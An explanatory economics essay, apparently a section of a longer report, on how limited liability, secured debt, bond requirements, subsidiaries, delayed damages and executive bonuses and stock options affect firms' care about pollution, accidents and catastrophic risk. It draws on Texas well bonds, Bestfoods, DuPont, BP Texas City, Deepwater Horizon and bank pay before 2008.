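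Suppose instead that the law paid the victim before the lender. The victim could then collect $500. The lender would get nothing after an accident, so it would demand a repayment of about $333 if there were no accident, which would reduce the owner's expected gain to $150. The secured loan therefore moves $30, on average, from the victim to the owner.

Che and Spier find that whether secured loans make a company careless depends on how much it borrows. Suppose the owner can reduce the chance of an accident from 20% to 10% through effort that costs $18. With a secured loan of $300, the owner has $200 to lose, so the effort saves an expected $20 and the owner makes it. If victims were paid before the lender, higher interest would leave the owner with only $167 to lose. The effort would then save an expected $16.70, and the owner wouldn't make it. Victims are also better off with the secured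 loan in this case. Their expected unpaid loss is $80 (a 10% chance of losing $800), compared with $100 if they were paid first (a 20% chance of losing $500).

But the owner has no reason to stop at $300. The owner can borrow another $200 secured on the fares, then spend or hide the cash, leaving nothing for a victim to collect. An accident would then cost the owner nothing, so the owner makes no effort to prevent one, and the victims' expected unpaid loss rises to $200.

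Two common proposals would stop the extra borrowing but weaken care. Paying victims before lenders has the effect just described. Making lenders pay any damages the owner cannot would weaken care further, because the lender would demand about $389 and leave the owner with only $111 to lose. Che and Spier would instead have lenders paid before victims up to a limit, here the $300 that the business needs, with any further loans repaid only after victims. The owner would then borrow $300 and take care. Setting that limit for a real company would be difficult, because someone would have to decide how much it needs to borrow.

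The taxi example also gives the lender no role except to set the interest rate. Bebchuk and Fried, whose earlier work Che and Spier discuss, argued that lenders would watch the borrower more closely if victims were paid before them. If lenders can see and influence a company's safety measures, paying victims first looks considerably better than it does in the example.

It is also unclear how often companies borrow for this reason. Listokin (2008), in *Is Secured Debt Used to Redistribute Value from Tort Claimants in Bankruptcy?*, tested the idea on publicly traded American companies. Those facing very large injury claims should have the most to gain from secured debt, but Listokin found that they had less of it than otherwise similar companies. Companies that went bankrupt over asbestos claims had considerably less secured debt a year before bankruptcy than the average bankrupt company had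 at that point.

This is good evidence that large listed companies don't routinely use secured loans to avoid paying victims. Listokin suggests that lenders ask for security mainly when they doubt a borrower's promises, and that large companies with steady incomes, such as cigarette makers, can reassure lenders without it. Small private companies may behave differently. Che and Spier cite a study by Ulph and Valentini, which found that greater environmental liability led companies to borrow more from banks, and that the effect was smaller when banks could be liable too.

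Even the taxi owners' motives are unclear. Much of their debt predated the accidents, and a person who needs a $275,000 medallion to start work may borrow against it simply because they can't buy it otherwise. But some owners illegally borrowed more after courts had found them liable, which is much harder to explain innocently.

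## What industrial firms did when their liability changed

Comparing rich companies with poor ones can't show how liability affects their behaviour, because companies partly choose how much they own, how much they borrow and how dangerous their business is. A better test is a change in the law that companies did not choose and that affected some of them more than others. Economists have studied two such changes. In 1998, the US Supreme Court reduced companies' exposure to liability by making it harder to collect clean-up costs from a polluter's parent company. In 2001, Texas increased the exposure of oil and gas drillers by making them guarantee money for damage they might leave behind.

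### Texas drillers and the bond rule

When an oil well stops producing, its owner has to plug it, because an unplugged well can leak methane and contaminate groundwater. Plugging earns nothing, so a driller with little money may prefer to go out of business and leave the state with an orphan well, meaning one whose owner is bankrupt or gone.

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied a Texas law that made this harder by requiring every driller to carry a bond or similar insurance, a promise by a bank or insurer to pay if the driller does not. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers set premiums based on a driller's finances and safety record, so a careless driller with few assets could expect to pay the most.

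Texas introduced the rule in a way that was close to an experiment. The Texas Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas, assigns each driller a month to renew its yearly licence. A driller needed the bond from its first renewal after February 2002. So for a year, some drillers had to carry a bond while others, who differed only in their renewal month, did not yet.

Boomhower's online appendix gives the share of drillers that left the industry each year, counting years from March to February.

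| Size of driller | Year before the rule | First year of the rule | Following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Third fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Most of these drillers are very small businesses. Those in the smallest fifth each took in less than about $27,000 a year, and those in the largest fifth took in about $1 million or more. Boomhower estimates that the rule raised the overall exit rate by 5 to 7 percentage points, from a base of about 10%, with no clear effect on the largest fifth. Shavell's model predicts this pattern, because a company that can already pay for its damage loses little when the law requires it to prove that it can. Exit rates were low the following year, which suggests that some of the drillers who left would have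 done so soon anyway.

Most of the production moved to other companies instead of disappearing, which limited the harm the rule could do by closing sound businesses that lacked cash. Output among the smallest 80% of drillers fell by about 5% when the bond took effect, and Boomhower found no measurable fall at licence renewal in the three years before or after. Among the smallest three-fifths, 15.6% of leases (the sites they had the right to drill) changed hands in the year of the rule, compared with 9.0% in neighbouring years. For their most productive leases, the figures were 12.8% and 3.9%. The buyers were mainly larger companies with better environmental records. Boomhower thinks that some of the production that did stop may not have been worth its cost, including the environmental damage.

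Before the rule, small drillers who left the industry orphaned about 9 wells for every 100 leases they had operated. Afterwards they orphaned about 3. The largest fifth of drillers had orphaned fewer than 2 per 100, and their rate did not change measurably. Across the state, newly orphaned wells fell from about 16 a month to about 3. Violations of water-protection rules fell by a little under a quarter on average.

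Part of this improvement came from bad drillers leaving and part from the remaining drillers operating more carefully. The American Economic Association's account mentions both, but it is hard to say how much each contributed. The distinction may not matter much to the public, but it matters for the theory because driving out a careless company is a different effect from making it careful.

Boomhower also reports that blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes from a well uncontrolled, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs. This result is the most relevant to accidents, but it is also the weakest. He could not reliably match blowouts to individual drillers, so the figure compares Texas as a whole before and after June 2001, when the law passed, nine months before any driller needed a bond. Drillers may have behaved better early to get a lower premium, or something else may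 have changed. Using neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison reduces the estimated fall to 51%. Exits did not jump in Louisiana in 2002, so a national shock probably did not cause the Texas results.

A bond restores a firm's liability only up to the bond's face value. *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift*, in the Texas Observer, reports that a company with 100 or more wells had to post a $250,000 bond, while plugging cost $20,000 to $40,000 a well. For a company with exactly 100 wells, the bond would cover at most an eighth of the plugging cost. By April 2026, Texas had more than 12,000 orphan wells, 37% more than a year earlier, according to Oil & Gas Watch. *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars as numbers, depths, and costs rise* (Cowan, 2026) puts the cost of dealing with them at $202 million. The Railroad Commission must start enforcing new rules on inactive wells in September 2027 (Texas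 Tribune, 2025).

This suggests that a fixed-size guarantee becomes less useful as wells get deeper and plugging gets more expensive. It doesn't contradict Boomhower, who measured what happened in the first few years.

### A ruling that protected parent companies

The second change reduced companies' exposure to liability. Under the American Superfund law of 1980, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can make polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, which costs an average of about $43 million per site. When the polluter is a subsidiary that cannot pay, the agency may try to collect from the parent company. Federal appeals courts disagreed about when it could. In areas with about half the country's plants, a parent might have to pay if it controlled the subsidiary or merely had the power to do so. Elsewhere, courts made parents pay only for abuses such as using the subsidiary to commit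 fraud.

In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests and held that a parent was liable as an operator only if it ran the polluting facility itself. Appointing the subsidiary's directors and approving its budget were not enough.

*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) uses the ruling to compare plants in regions where the law changed with plants in regions where it stayed roughly the same. The data cover plants belonging to 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003. The main calculations compare plants with the same parent and plants emitting the same chemical in the same year. This rules out many other explanations, such as a parent cutting costs everywhere or a chemical going out of use.

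In the five years after the ruling, the affected plants released 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground than the others. Superfund enforcement concentrates on ground pollution, and emissions into air and water did not change measurably. Plants without a parent company had nothing to gain from the ruling, and their ground pollution did not rise. If a regional boom or a change in local attitudes had caused the increase, ground pollution should have risen at those plants too. Releases of chemicals known to harm people increased about as much as releases of other chemicals.

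A plant might pollute more because it produces more or because it does less to prevent pollution. To check output, Akey and Appel used the ratio of this year's production to last year's, which plants report to the EPA. The ratio changed by less than one percentage point, which they could not distinguish from zero, and the number of employees did not rise. Among the steps plants take to reduce pollution, known as abatement, improvements to the production process, such as better equipment or piping, became 15–17% less common in their main estimates. The drop was larger at plants whose parent companies were listed on the stock market. Cheaper routines, such as record keeping and maintenance schedules, did not change.

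One would expect this if companies were cutting back on care. New equipment costs a lot up front, and much of its benefit comes from avoiding a clean-up that may be decades away. That benefit shrank once the parent expected to escape the bill for an insolvent subsidiary. Investors apparently expected parents to gain. Shares in the more exposed parents rose by roughly 1% relative to the others around the Supreme Court hearing in March 1998. They did not rise further when the decision came in June, perhaps because the hearing had already made the outcome fairly clear.

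As expected, the ruling mattered most where the subsidiary was likely to run out of money. Pollution rose at subsidiaries with below-average credit scores but not at those with good ones. The increase was about four times as large among parents already paying for a clean-up somewhere as among other listed parents, and about three times as large among parents closer to financial distress. In Gilje's study, by contrast, distress made oil and gas companies more cautious, perhaps because lenders stood to lose money from a dry well, whereas pollution mostly harms other people.

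Executive pay seems to have mattered too, though the evidence is suggestive at most. Emissions rose measurably only where executives' pay was more sensitive to the volatility of the company's shares. Akey and Appel found no such difference when they divided companies by how much executives gained from a higher share price. They advise caution about all these comparisons between groups, because the affected and unaffected plants within each group also differed in other ways.

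The main result is stronger, though it has weaknesses. Plants report their own emissions, and pounds of waste are a poor measure of harm. Nearly 85% of the observations show no ground pollution, so the headline percentage combines plants that started polluting with plants that polluted more. Among plants already polluting, the increase was still 7.5–9.6%. The ruling may also have made the EPA less willing to pursue nearly insolvent subsidiaries, in which case companies may have been responding partly to weaker enforcement and not only to the parent's new protection.

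### Moving the danger into smaller companies

A large company can also protect its assets from victims' claims by having a separate business do the dangerous work. *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) examines this in industries where workers may fall ill many years after exposure. The delay gives the company time to hand the work to a business that may have few assets, or may no longer exist, by the time the victims sue.

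Ringleb and Wiggins linked changes in American liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial shifts in how quickly small companies entered risky industries. They concluded that companies' efforts to shed liability might be a serious problem. But a count of new companies cannot show why they were founded. If higher liability raises costs for established producers, prices may rise and attract newcomers who have no plan to avoid paying damages.

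Together with the Texas results, this suggests that the form of liability matters. The prospect of larger damages can encourage small companies to enter a dangerous business, because they are least able to pay. Requiring a bond discourages them, because they have to pay for their risk before they start.

More recent evidence about wells fits the same pattern. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) found that wells with little revenue left were the most likely to change hands, and that they tended to go to companies with less revenue. A summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), gives figures for California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023. Among wells that had stopped producing, those that had been sold were 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged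 five years later. The gap was about 9 points between wells that went from a large company to a small one and wells that large companies kept.

Operating costs, rather than liability, can explain some of these sales. A small operator with low costs can sometimes make money from a well that a large company would close, and wells sold to small companies were more likely to stay in production. But low costs do not explain why small companies plugged fewer of the wells that had stopped producing. A company may have both reasons to sell the same old well, which makes it difficult for a regulator to forbid sales that escape liability without also stopping sales that keep wells producing.

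Companies can create a similar separation without selling anything. Lee and Bansal studied 7,400 business sites owned by the 67 largest American chemical groups, according to a March 2024 summary by the Strategic Management Society. Each additional layer of subsidiaries was associated with 39% more toxic emissions. Groups based in states with strict environmental rules tended to hold their dirtiest sites further down the chain of ownership, while those in lenient states were about as likely to hold them directly as further down.

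This is a correlation, and the society acknowledges in its summary that it does not prove an attempt to escape penalties. A group that buys a chemical manufacturer may keep it as a separate company, with its own subsidiaries, for reasons unrelated to pollution. The 39% difference is also several times larger than the increase after *Bestfoods*. Much of it probably reflects differences between the plants at the top and the bottom of a group.

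### DuPont and the value of delay

So far, companies have escaped liability because they could not pay. DuPont, one of the most respected American manufacturers, could pay and eventually did. For six decades, it released PFOA, a toxic chemical also known as C8 that it used to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, ask why lawsuits, regulators and concern for the company's reputation failed to stop the pollution.

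The pollution eventually cost DuPont around a billion dollars. Using internal documents that came out in court, Shapira and Zingales argue that polluting was the profitable choice at the time, given a reasonable estimate of the chance of being caught, even though prevention would have cost less than the damage to people's health. The long lag between releasing the chemical and paying for it was crucial. They reject the explanations that DuPont made a mistake, that its managers acted against shareholders' interests, and that the company did not know about the danger.

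A long delay before damages are due can lead a company to pollute even if it could easily afford to pay them. Suppose such a company can spend $30 million today to prevent pollution that would do $1 billion of harm. If it doesn't, there is a 25% chance that it will have to pay the full $1 billion in thirty years. The company expects to earn 8% a year on its money, so $1 billion in thirty years is worth only about $99 million to it today. Multiplying that by the 25% chance gives an expected cost of about $25 million, which is less than the cost of prevention, so the company pollutes.

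Distant losses can reasonably count for less than immediate ones, so the delay is not unfair in itself if the harm also comes late, but victims may suffer long before the company pays. If they fall ill after ten years, their loss is worth about $463 million today, even at the company's own 8% rate. Courts could correct for the gap by adding interest from the date of the harm. In the example, that would raise the company's expected cost to about $116 million, and the company would pay for prevention. Interest would not correct for the three cases in four in which the company never pays.

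Requiring DuPont to hold more capital or carry a bond would not have solved this problem. Earlier detection might have, because DuPont would have been more likely to pay, and to pay sooner.

The DuPont case is good evidence that a rich company can find pollution profitable, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Researchers know about it in such detail because victims sued and obtained the documents. The conclusion also depends on what chance of detection it was reasonable to assume when the decision was made decades ago, which may be hard to judge fairly for people who know the outcome.

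### From frequent harms to rare ones

Boomhower could measure the effect of the Texas rule because drillers were orphaning wells every month, and Akey and Appel had about half a million reports of emissions. Catastrophes are too rare to produce this much data. Suppose a weaker liability rule doubled a company's yearly chance of a disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. A researcher would need about 24,000 company-years of observations under each rule, or 1,200 years in an industry of twenty companies, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

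Researchers therefore have to reason from smaller harms, which may require different precautions than catastrophes do. A driller can prevent most water-protection violations by running its wells properly, but limiting the damage from a blowout takes separate equipment and planning, which the company in the containment example skipped. A drop in violations would not show whether a driller had made these preparations, and a single blowout such as the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010 can do more damage than thousands of ordinary violations.

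Insurers also know much more about frequent harms than about rare ones. They can charge a careless driller more because its record shows past violations. A tail risk rarely shows up in a company's record, so requiring a bond or insurance might do less to encourage caution about disasters.

The Texas results differ most clearly by company size, and that difference is the hardest part to apply to catastrophes. Large drillers hardly changed their behaviour, presumably because they could already afford to plug their wells. No company could pay for a large enough catastrophe, so in theory even a very large company should treat one as a small driller treats an unplugged well. But a large company also has franchise value to protect, which a driller with revenue of $27,000 a year mostly lacks. None of these studies includes a large company facing a harm far beyond its assets, so they do not show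 which of the two effects would be stronger.

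## How bonuses and stock options reward risk

A large company's future profits give its owners a reason to be careful, but managers make most of the decisions and may not lose much when the company does. A bonus can give them a convex payoff even at a company that could pay for all the harm it does.

### A bonus that never goes below zero

Suppose a manager receives 10% of each year's profit and repays nothing after a loss. The manager can adopt a strategy that earns the company $20 million a year but has a 2% chance each year of losing $2 billion. If the loss occurs, the strategy ends.

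The company's expected result in a year is 0.98 × 20 − 0.02 × 2,000 = −20.4. The manager's expected bonus is 0.98 × 2 = 1.96. Over five years, the manager expects 2 × (0.98 + 0.98² + … + 0.98⁵), which is about 9.4, while the company expects to lose about 98. There is a 90% chance that the loss doesn't occur in that time, in which case the manager collects the full 10 and the board sees five profitable years.

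The manager would refuse the strategy only if he or she stood to lose more than 98 in the disaster, counting salary, shares and reputation. Some founders have that much at stake, but most hired managers probably don't. Critics of bank pay before 2008 had bonuses like this in mind, though the arithmetic is the same in any business.

Whether shareholders object depends on how much the company owns. The table gives each group's expected result for one year, assuming the loss is damages owed to outsiders.

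| | Company with assets of 500 | Company with assets of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Shareholders | +7.6 | −22.4 |
| Outsiders | −30.0 | 0 |
| Everyone together | −20.4 | −20.4 |

Shareholders of the richer company have a good reason to change the manager's pay, but shareholders of the poorer company gain from the strategy, so they would keep the bonus. Making managers think like shareholders would therefore solve the problem only at companies with assets above about 880.

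### Stock options

A stock option gives a manager the right to buy the company's shares at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. A manager with a million options at $50 gains $20 million if the shares rise to $70, and nothing if they fall to $30 or to zero. A share in an indebted company already resembles an option, so a stock option in that company is in effect an option on an option.

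By the end of the 1990s, options made up about half the pay of chief executives at the large American companies in the S&P 500, according to *How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?* (Shue and Townsend, 2017). Companies later used options less, but many switched to shares that a manager receives only if the company meets a target. Like options, these shares pay nothing below some level of performance and more above it.

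Economists describe a manager's holdings by their delta and vega. Delta is the change in the holdings' value when the share price moves by 1%. Vega is the change when the shares' volatility, the yearly spread of their returns, rises by one percentage point. Suppose the million options have four years to run, the shares trade at $50 with a volatility of 30%, and there are no dividends or interest. The Black-Scholes formula values the options at about $11.8 million, with a delta of about $309,000 and a vega of about $381,000. Ordinary shares worth $11.8 million would have a delta of $118,000 and, if the company had no debt, a vega of zero.

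Vega can miss a tail risk. Suppose a strategy has a 98% chance of raising the share price from $50 to $50.50 and a 2% chance of making the shares worthless. On average, shareholders lose 51 cents a share, but the holder of an option to buy at $50 that is about to expire gains 49 cents.

Managers can also cash out early, by exercising their options and selling the shares before a risk turns into a loss. Someone who did so at $70 would keep the $20 million even if the company failed a year later. Companies limit this through vesting, a waiting period before managers can exercise their options. Brisley (2004), in *Executive Stock Options*, argues that vesting can make managers too cautious, because the share price may rise far above the exercise price while they wait, leaving them with a lot to lose. Brisley proposes letting more options vest as the share price rises. That may suit a company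 that wants managers to take profitable commercial risks, but it would also let managers running a tail risk cash out sooner.

### Why options can make a manager cautious

Suppose the share price has reached $70, so the million options at $50 are worth $20 million if the manager exercises them now. A gamble would move the price to either $95 or $45, at even odds. The options would then pay $45 million or nothing, an average of $22.5 million, but many people would rather keep the $20 million. If the exercise price were $70 instead, the options would be worth nothing if exercised now, so the manager would lose nothing by gambling and would take the gamble.

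Carpenter (2000), in *Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?*, worked out the best strategy for a risk-averse manager with an option on the assets he controls. As the assets' value approaches zero, he increases his risk without limit. In other conditions, he may take less risk than he would with his own money, and giving him more options makes him reduce volatility. Ross (2004) made a related objection, which Shue and Townsend call the magnification effect. Options expose a manager to the share price much more than shares of equal value do, as the two deltas above illustrate, so a risk-averse manager may respond by making the company safer.

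How much this protects outsiders depends on how cautious the manager is. Suppose the manager in the bonus example has $20 million in options that a disaster would wipe out and $5 million elsewhere. A common assumption, called logarithmic utility, is that a given percentage change in wealth matters equally to rich and poor. A manager with logarithmic utility would still adopt the strategy, and would value one year of it as much as a guaranteed $1.1 million. A manager twice as risk-averse, by economists' usual measure, would narrowly refuse. But if the yearly chance of disaster were 0.1% instead of 2%, even this manager would accept.

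### Three tests of option pay

Companies that want to take risks may choose to pay in options, so economists have again relied on changes from outside the company, this time in pay or risk.

One such change was an American accounting rule, FAS 123R, which took effect in 2005. Until then, companies could report the cost of an option as the gap between the share's market price and the exercise price, which was normally zero on the day of the grant. The new rule made them report the option's fair value as an expense. Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu (2012), in *Stock Options and Managerial Incentives for Risk Taking*, estimate that the share of CEO pay in options fell by about 17 percentage points. Companies replaced options mainly with bonuses, restricted stock (shares with limits on when managers can sell them) and long-term awards. Vega fell significantly and delta changed only modestly. If convexity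 drives risk-taking, these companies should have become safer, but Hayes and colleagues found little sign of this in the companies' investment, borrowing or share prices.

Carline, Pryshchepa and Wang (2023), in *CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe*, studied the same rule and reached the opposite conclusion. They found that risk fell by about 8% more at companies that had high option expenses before the change than at those with low ones. Part of the disagreement comes from how they measured risk. They treated each company as a collection of businesses and estimated the risk of that collection, rather than using the company's own share price. Total investment did not change, but managers opened safer lines of business and closed riskier ones. The new lines had poorer growth prospects, so the caution probably cost shareholders money. *The Causal Effect of Option Pay on Corporate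 Risk* reports another effect that a measure of total investment would miss. Oil and gas producers that cut option pay because of the rule did more hedging, which protects a company against falls in energy prices.

The accounting rule is an imperfect experiment in both cases. Companies had debated it for years, and Gormley, Matsa and Milbourn (2013), in *CEO Compensation and Corporate Risk*, note that more than a hundred had voluntarily adopted the new method as early as 2002. Shue and Townsend add that many of the shares that replaced options came with performance targets, so pay may have stayed more convex than it appeared.

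Gormley and colleagues instead studied what happened when companies' risk changed. When scientists identify a chemical as a carcinogen, companies whose workers have already handled it face a greater chance of expensive lawsuits and regulation. Managers could not have chosen their pay with this news in mind. The study used new listings of carcinogens between 1985 and 2004 to compare 143 companies in exposed industries with 341 others. The variance of the exposed companies' share returns rose by about 0.10 on average, and the rise was about 50% larger where the CEO's vega was one standard deviation higher. CEOs with higher vega also cut research spending less, built up less cash and were less likely to buy unrelated businesses, a common way to spread risk.

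The CEOs of exposed companies also exercised about $2 million more in options than other CEOs in the year the risk rose, and about $1 million more the year after. The timing suggests that executives reduce their own exposure when a large loss becomes more likely, though they were not necessarily exploiting secret knowledge, since the news was public. Boards reduced the vega of new pay almost at once, but the vega of the CEOs' total holdings took about six years to fall measurably because they still had their old options.

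Of the three tests, this one is the most relevant to catastrophic risks because it concerns large and uncertain damages. Its main weakness is that CEOs with high vega may already have been bolder, although the results held when Gormley and colleagues controlled for the CEO's age and tenure and the company's finances. The study also did not measure whether companies protected workers better. Buying an unrelated business reduces managers' financial risk but does not protect a worker who handles a carcinogen. Holding more cash might at least help the company pay damages.

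Many boards fix the value of a CEO's yearly option grant for about two years and then raise it, so option pay jumps on a schedule that has little to do with current events. Shue and Townsend used data on American companies from 1992 to 2010 to predict these jumps from each CEO's earlier schedule. In a second test, they used plans that fix the number of options instead. The same number of options is worth more after the share price rises, so an industry boom raises option pay under these plans but not under fixed-value ones.

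The two tests gave similar results. A 10% increase in new options raised share-price volatility by 2.8% to 4.2%. In scheduled years when option pay did not rise, risk did not rise either. Because more options raise both delta and vega, the tests measure their combined effect. Carpenter and Ross had questioned whether that effect increases risk, and on average it did. The effect was three to five times as large when the new options were a big part of the CEO's total, which fits their argument that a manager who already holds many options becomes more cautious. *Can Employee Stock Options Contribute to Less Risk-Taking?* (2019) finds a similar pattern in research spending, which rises with vega, but less so at higher levels of vega.

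Gormley and colleagues criticised an earlier version of this work for assuming that boards choose these plans without thinking about risk. The 2017 version relies only on the timing of the jumps. Shue and Townsend found that the jumps did not coincide with product launches, expiring debt or changes of CEO. This is good evidence that options modestly increase risk at a typical large company.

Nearly half of the extra volatility came from borrowing, and the effect on investment was too small to measure reliably. More borrowing can leave accident victims with less to collect, as with the New York taxis, but Shue and Townsend's results do not show whether options make managers spend less on preventing explosions. Akey and Appel provide the closest evidence on physical harm, a suggestive link between pollution and pay that is sensitive to volatility.

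### What an injury rate leaves out

Companies in dangerous industries often tie part of a bonus to safety. Such a bonus is only as good as its measure of safety. The usual measure is the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked, which is roughly a year's work for 100 people.

Suppose a company with 20,000 workers records 150 injuries a year, a rate of 0.75 per 100 workers. An explosion that kills 11 workers adds 11 incidents and raises the rate to about 0.81. If the company had 11 fewer sprains and cut fingers that year, the rate would not change. The rate excludes oil spills and injuries to people outside the company.

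The injury rate is also a poor guide to the chance of a future explosion. Gloves, handrails and careful driving prevent most ordinary injuries, but preventing an explosion depends on process safety, which means keeping dangerous liquids and gases under control through sound equipment, working alarms and good procedures. A company can lower its injury rate while neglecting process safety. A bonus for low injury rates also gives people a reason not to report injuries.

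On March 23, 2005, flammable liquid overfilled a drum at BP's refinery in Texas City and shot out of its stack, and the explosions that followed killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). The board's chair, Carolyn Merritt, said that BP had often assessed risks at its refineries but had concentrated on personal safety (Claims Journal, 2007). Senior managers and directors either did not receive information about process safety or did not act on it.

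EHS Today's *CSB: Lack of OSHA Oversight Played Role in BP Blast* reports that the Chemical Safety Board found a senior BP official had ordered a 25% cut in fixed spending at the company's refineries in 1999. The board concluded that years of cost-cutting by BP and the previous owner, Amoco, had left the plant vulnerable to catastrophe. BP disputed this, and its own investigation did not list budgets among the root causes. A bonus for low costs and few injuries could reward a manager for putting off replacing an unsafe drum, since the saving would appear in the accounts at once and the danger would not affect the injury rate. But a manager ordered to cut spending by a quarter might put it off without any bonus, so the cuts alone don't show that pay contributed.

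The link between pay and the injury rate is easier to see at Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. The rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees. According to Transocean's *Form 10-K/A* (2011), executives' cash bonuses for 2010 depended on safety, financial results, new rig construction and a company-wide software project. The safety part gave equal weight to the injury rate and a "potential severity" rate, and both improved across the fleet. The company therefore told shareholders that 2010 was "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history". Transocean (2011) later had to explain this claim in a letter to the SEC.

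Transocean's pay committee awarded executives 44.8% of their target bonuses. Fortune's *Bonuses come first at Transocean* (2011) put the total for five executives at $898,282, with a quarter of it tied to safety. The SEC asked why the committee had withheld bonuses after deaths in 2008 and 2009 but paid them for 2010. It also wanted the company to disclose how the Deepwater Horizon's severity rate compared with those of its other rigs, a comparison that a fleet-wide average would hide.

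The evidence does not show that this bonus caused the explosion. The safety part was a small share of executives' pay. The new CEO had a salary of $900,000, a target bonus of the same amount, and a target of $5.4 million in stock options and other long-term awards. If a quarter of his target bonus depended on safety, that was about $225,000, or 3% of the total. Transocean had also withheld the 2009 bonuses, partly to give executives a stronger reason to prevent deaths, but the disaster still happened.

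The better-supported criticism is that companies tracked the wrong measures. The Chemical Safety Board found that both BP and Transocean had concentrated on injury rates before the 2010 explosion, and one of its investigators saw an "eerie resemblance" to Texas City, according to Insurance Journal (2012). Paying managers to reduce leaks of liquid and gas would give them a more useful target, because leaks happen often enough to count and some are early stages of an explosion. But that target would still leave out containment equipment, such as the device that seals a well after a blowout.

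## What bank failures show about pay and personal liability

Disasters like the Deepwater Horizon explosion are too rare for economists to compare executive pay at companies with and without one. The 2008 financial crisis hurt almost every large American bank, but some much more than others, so economists could check whether the worst-hit banks had paid their executives differently.

### Bank pay before the crisis

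Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, studied 98 banks with combined assets of $12.3 trillion and had complete CEO data for 95 of them. They compared each CEO's pay and holdings at the end of 2006 with the bank's profits and share returns during the crisis, which they dated from July 2007 to December 2008.

After controlling for banks' size and stock-market valuation, Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that banks with larger CEO cash bonuses, which critics had blamed along with stock options, did no worse than others. The average bonus was 2.8 times salary, and the median was 0.9 times. Banks whose CEOs' options had a high vega, which measures how much a manager gains from volatility, also did no worse.

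A CEO's delta is the amount the CEO gains when the bank's shares rise by 1%, and the median was about $500,000. A delta one standard deviation higher was associated with a share return 9.6 percentage points lower and a return on equity 10.5 points lower, although one might expect CEOs with more at stake to run safer banks.

These CEOs also lost a great deal of their own money. Between the end of 2006 and the end of 2008, the average CEO lost $31.5 million on their shares and the median CEO $5.1 million. More than three-quarters reported selling no shares, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no record of any CEO hedging against a fall in the share price. They conclude that the CEOs took risks that looked good for shareholders at the time but turned out badly.

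In an earlier version of the study, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2009) wrote that "Bank CEO incentives cannot be blamed for the credit crisis". In the 2010 version, they wrote only that a lack of alignment with shareholders cannot be blamed. This narrower claim leaves open the possibility that CEOs took too much risk because they wanted what their shareholders wanted.

### The money executives had already taken out

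The most striking losses were at Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that collapsed in 2008. Each chief executive lost more than $900 million on paper between the peak of his bank's share price in early 2007 and its collapse. Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, reply that these losses leave out what executives had collected in earlier years. The table shows their figures for the top five executives at each bank, in millions of 2009 dollars.

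| | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses, 2000–2008 | 327 | 164 |
| Net proceeds from shares and options, 2000–2008 | 1,106 | 850 |
| Total taken out | 1,433 | 1,014 |
| Value of their holdings at the start of 2000 | about 800 | about 600 |

Some of this money was wealth the executives already had in 2000, but after subtracting it, they still gained roughly $600 million at Bear Stearns and $400 million at Lehman. Shareholders who held on from 2000 to 2008 lost most of their investment. Neither bank made executives repay bonuses for the record profits of earlier years.

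Bebchuk and colleagues accept that executives who still held so many shares did not expect a collapse in 2008. They argue that in the years before, executives could profit from short-term results while the risk of a later disaster grew.

Bhagat and Bolton (2011) made a similar calculation in *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform* for the CEOs of 14 large institutions, including the insurer AIG and the mortgage lender Countrywide. They added up the CEOs' salaries, bonuses and net share sales, then subtracted their losses on shares in 2008. The result, in millions of dollars, depends on the starting year.

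| Period | Taken out | Lost in 2008 | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2008 | 2,662 | 2,013 | +649 |
| 2002–2008 | 2,065 | 2,013 | +52 |
| 2004–2008 | 1,601 | 2,013 | −412 |

The result also depends on what each study subtracts. Suppose an executive's shares were worth 10 in 2000 and 100 in 2007, and the executive sold 30 at the peak and lost the other 70. Bhagat and Bolton's method subtracts the 70 lost and puts the executive 40 behind, while the method of Bebchuk and colleagues subtracts the original 10 and puts the same executive 20 ahead. This helps explain why Lehman's top five did well in the Bebchuk study while its chief executive finished $311 million behind in Bhagat and Bolton's.

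### How a gamble can look like a mistake

How much executives lost or gained does not show whether their pay encouraged the risk. Suppose a CEO has $60 million in the bank's shares and $5 million elsewhere. A risky strategy brings in a bonus of $10 million a year, but each year there is a 5% chance that the bank collapses, in which case the shares become worthless and the CEO gets no bonus. On average, the CEO gains 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 60, or $6.5 million a year. Even a CEO with the logarithmic utility described earlier would narrowly prefer the risky strategy.

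If the bank then collapses, this CEO loses $60 million without having sold a share. A CEO who wrongly believed that the bank was safe would look the same to an outside observer. Not selling shows that the CEO did not expect a collapse just then, which is also true of a gambler who thinks the chance is 5%.

Bonuses already paid out make a CEO more willing to accept the next gamble. The CEO with $5 million elsewhere would tolerate a yearly chance of collapse of up to about 5.3%. With $60 million elsewhere and the same shareholding, the CEO would tolerate up to about 10.4%.

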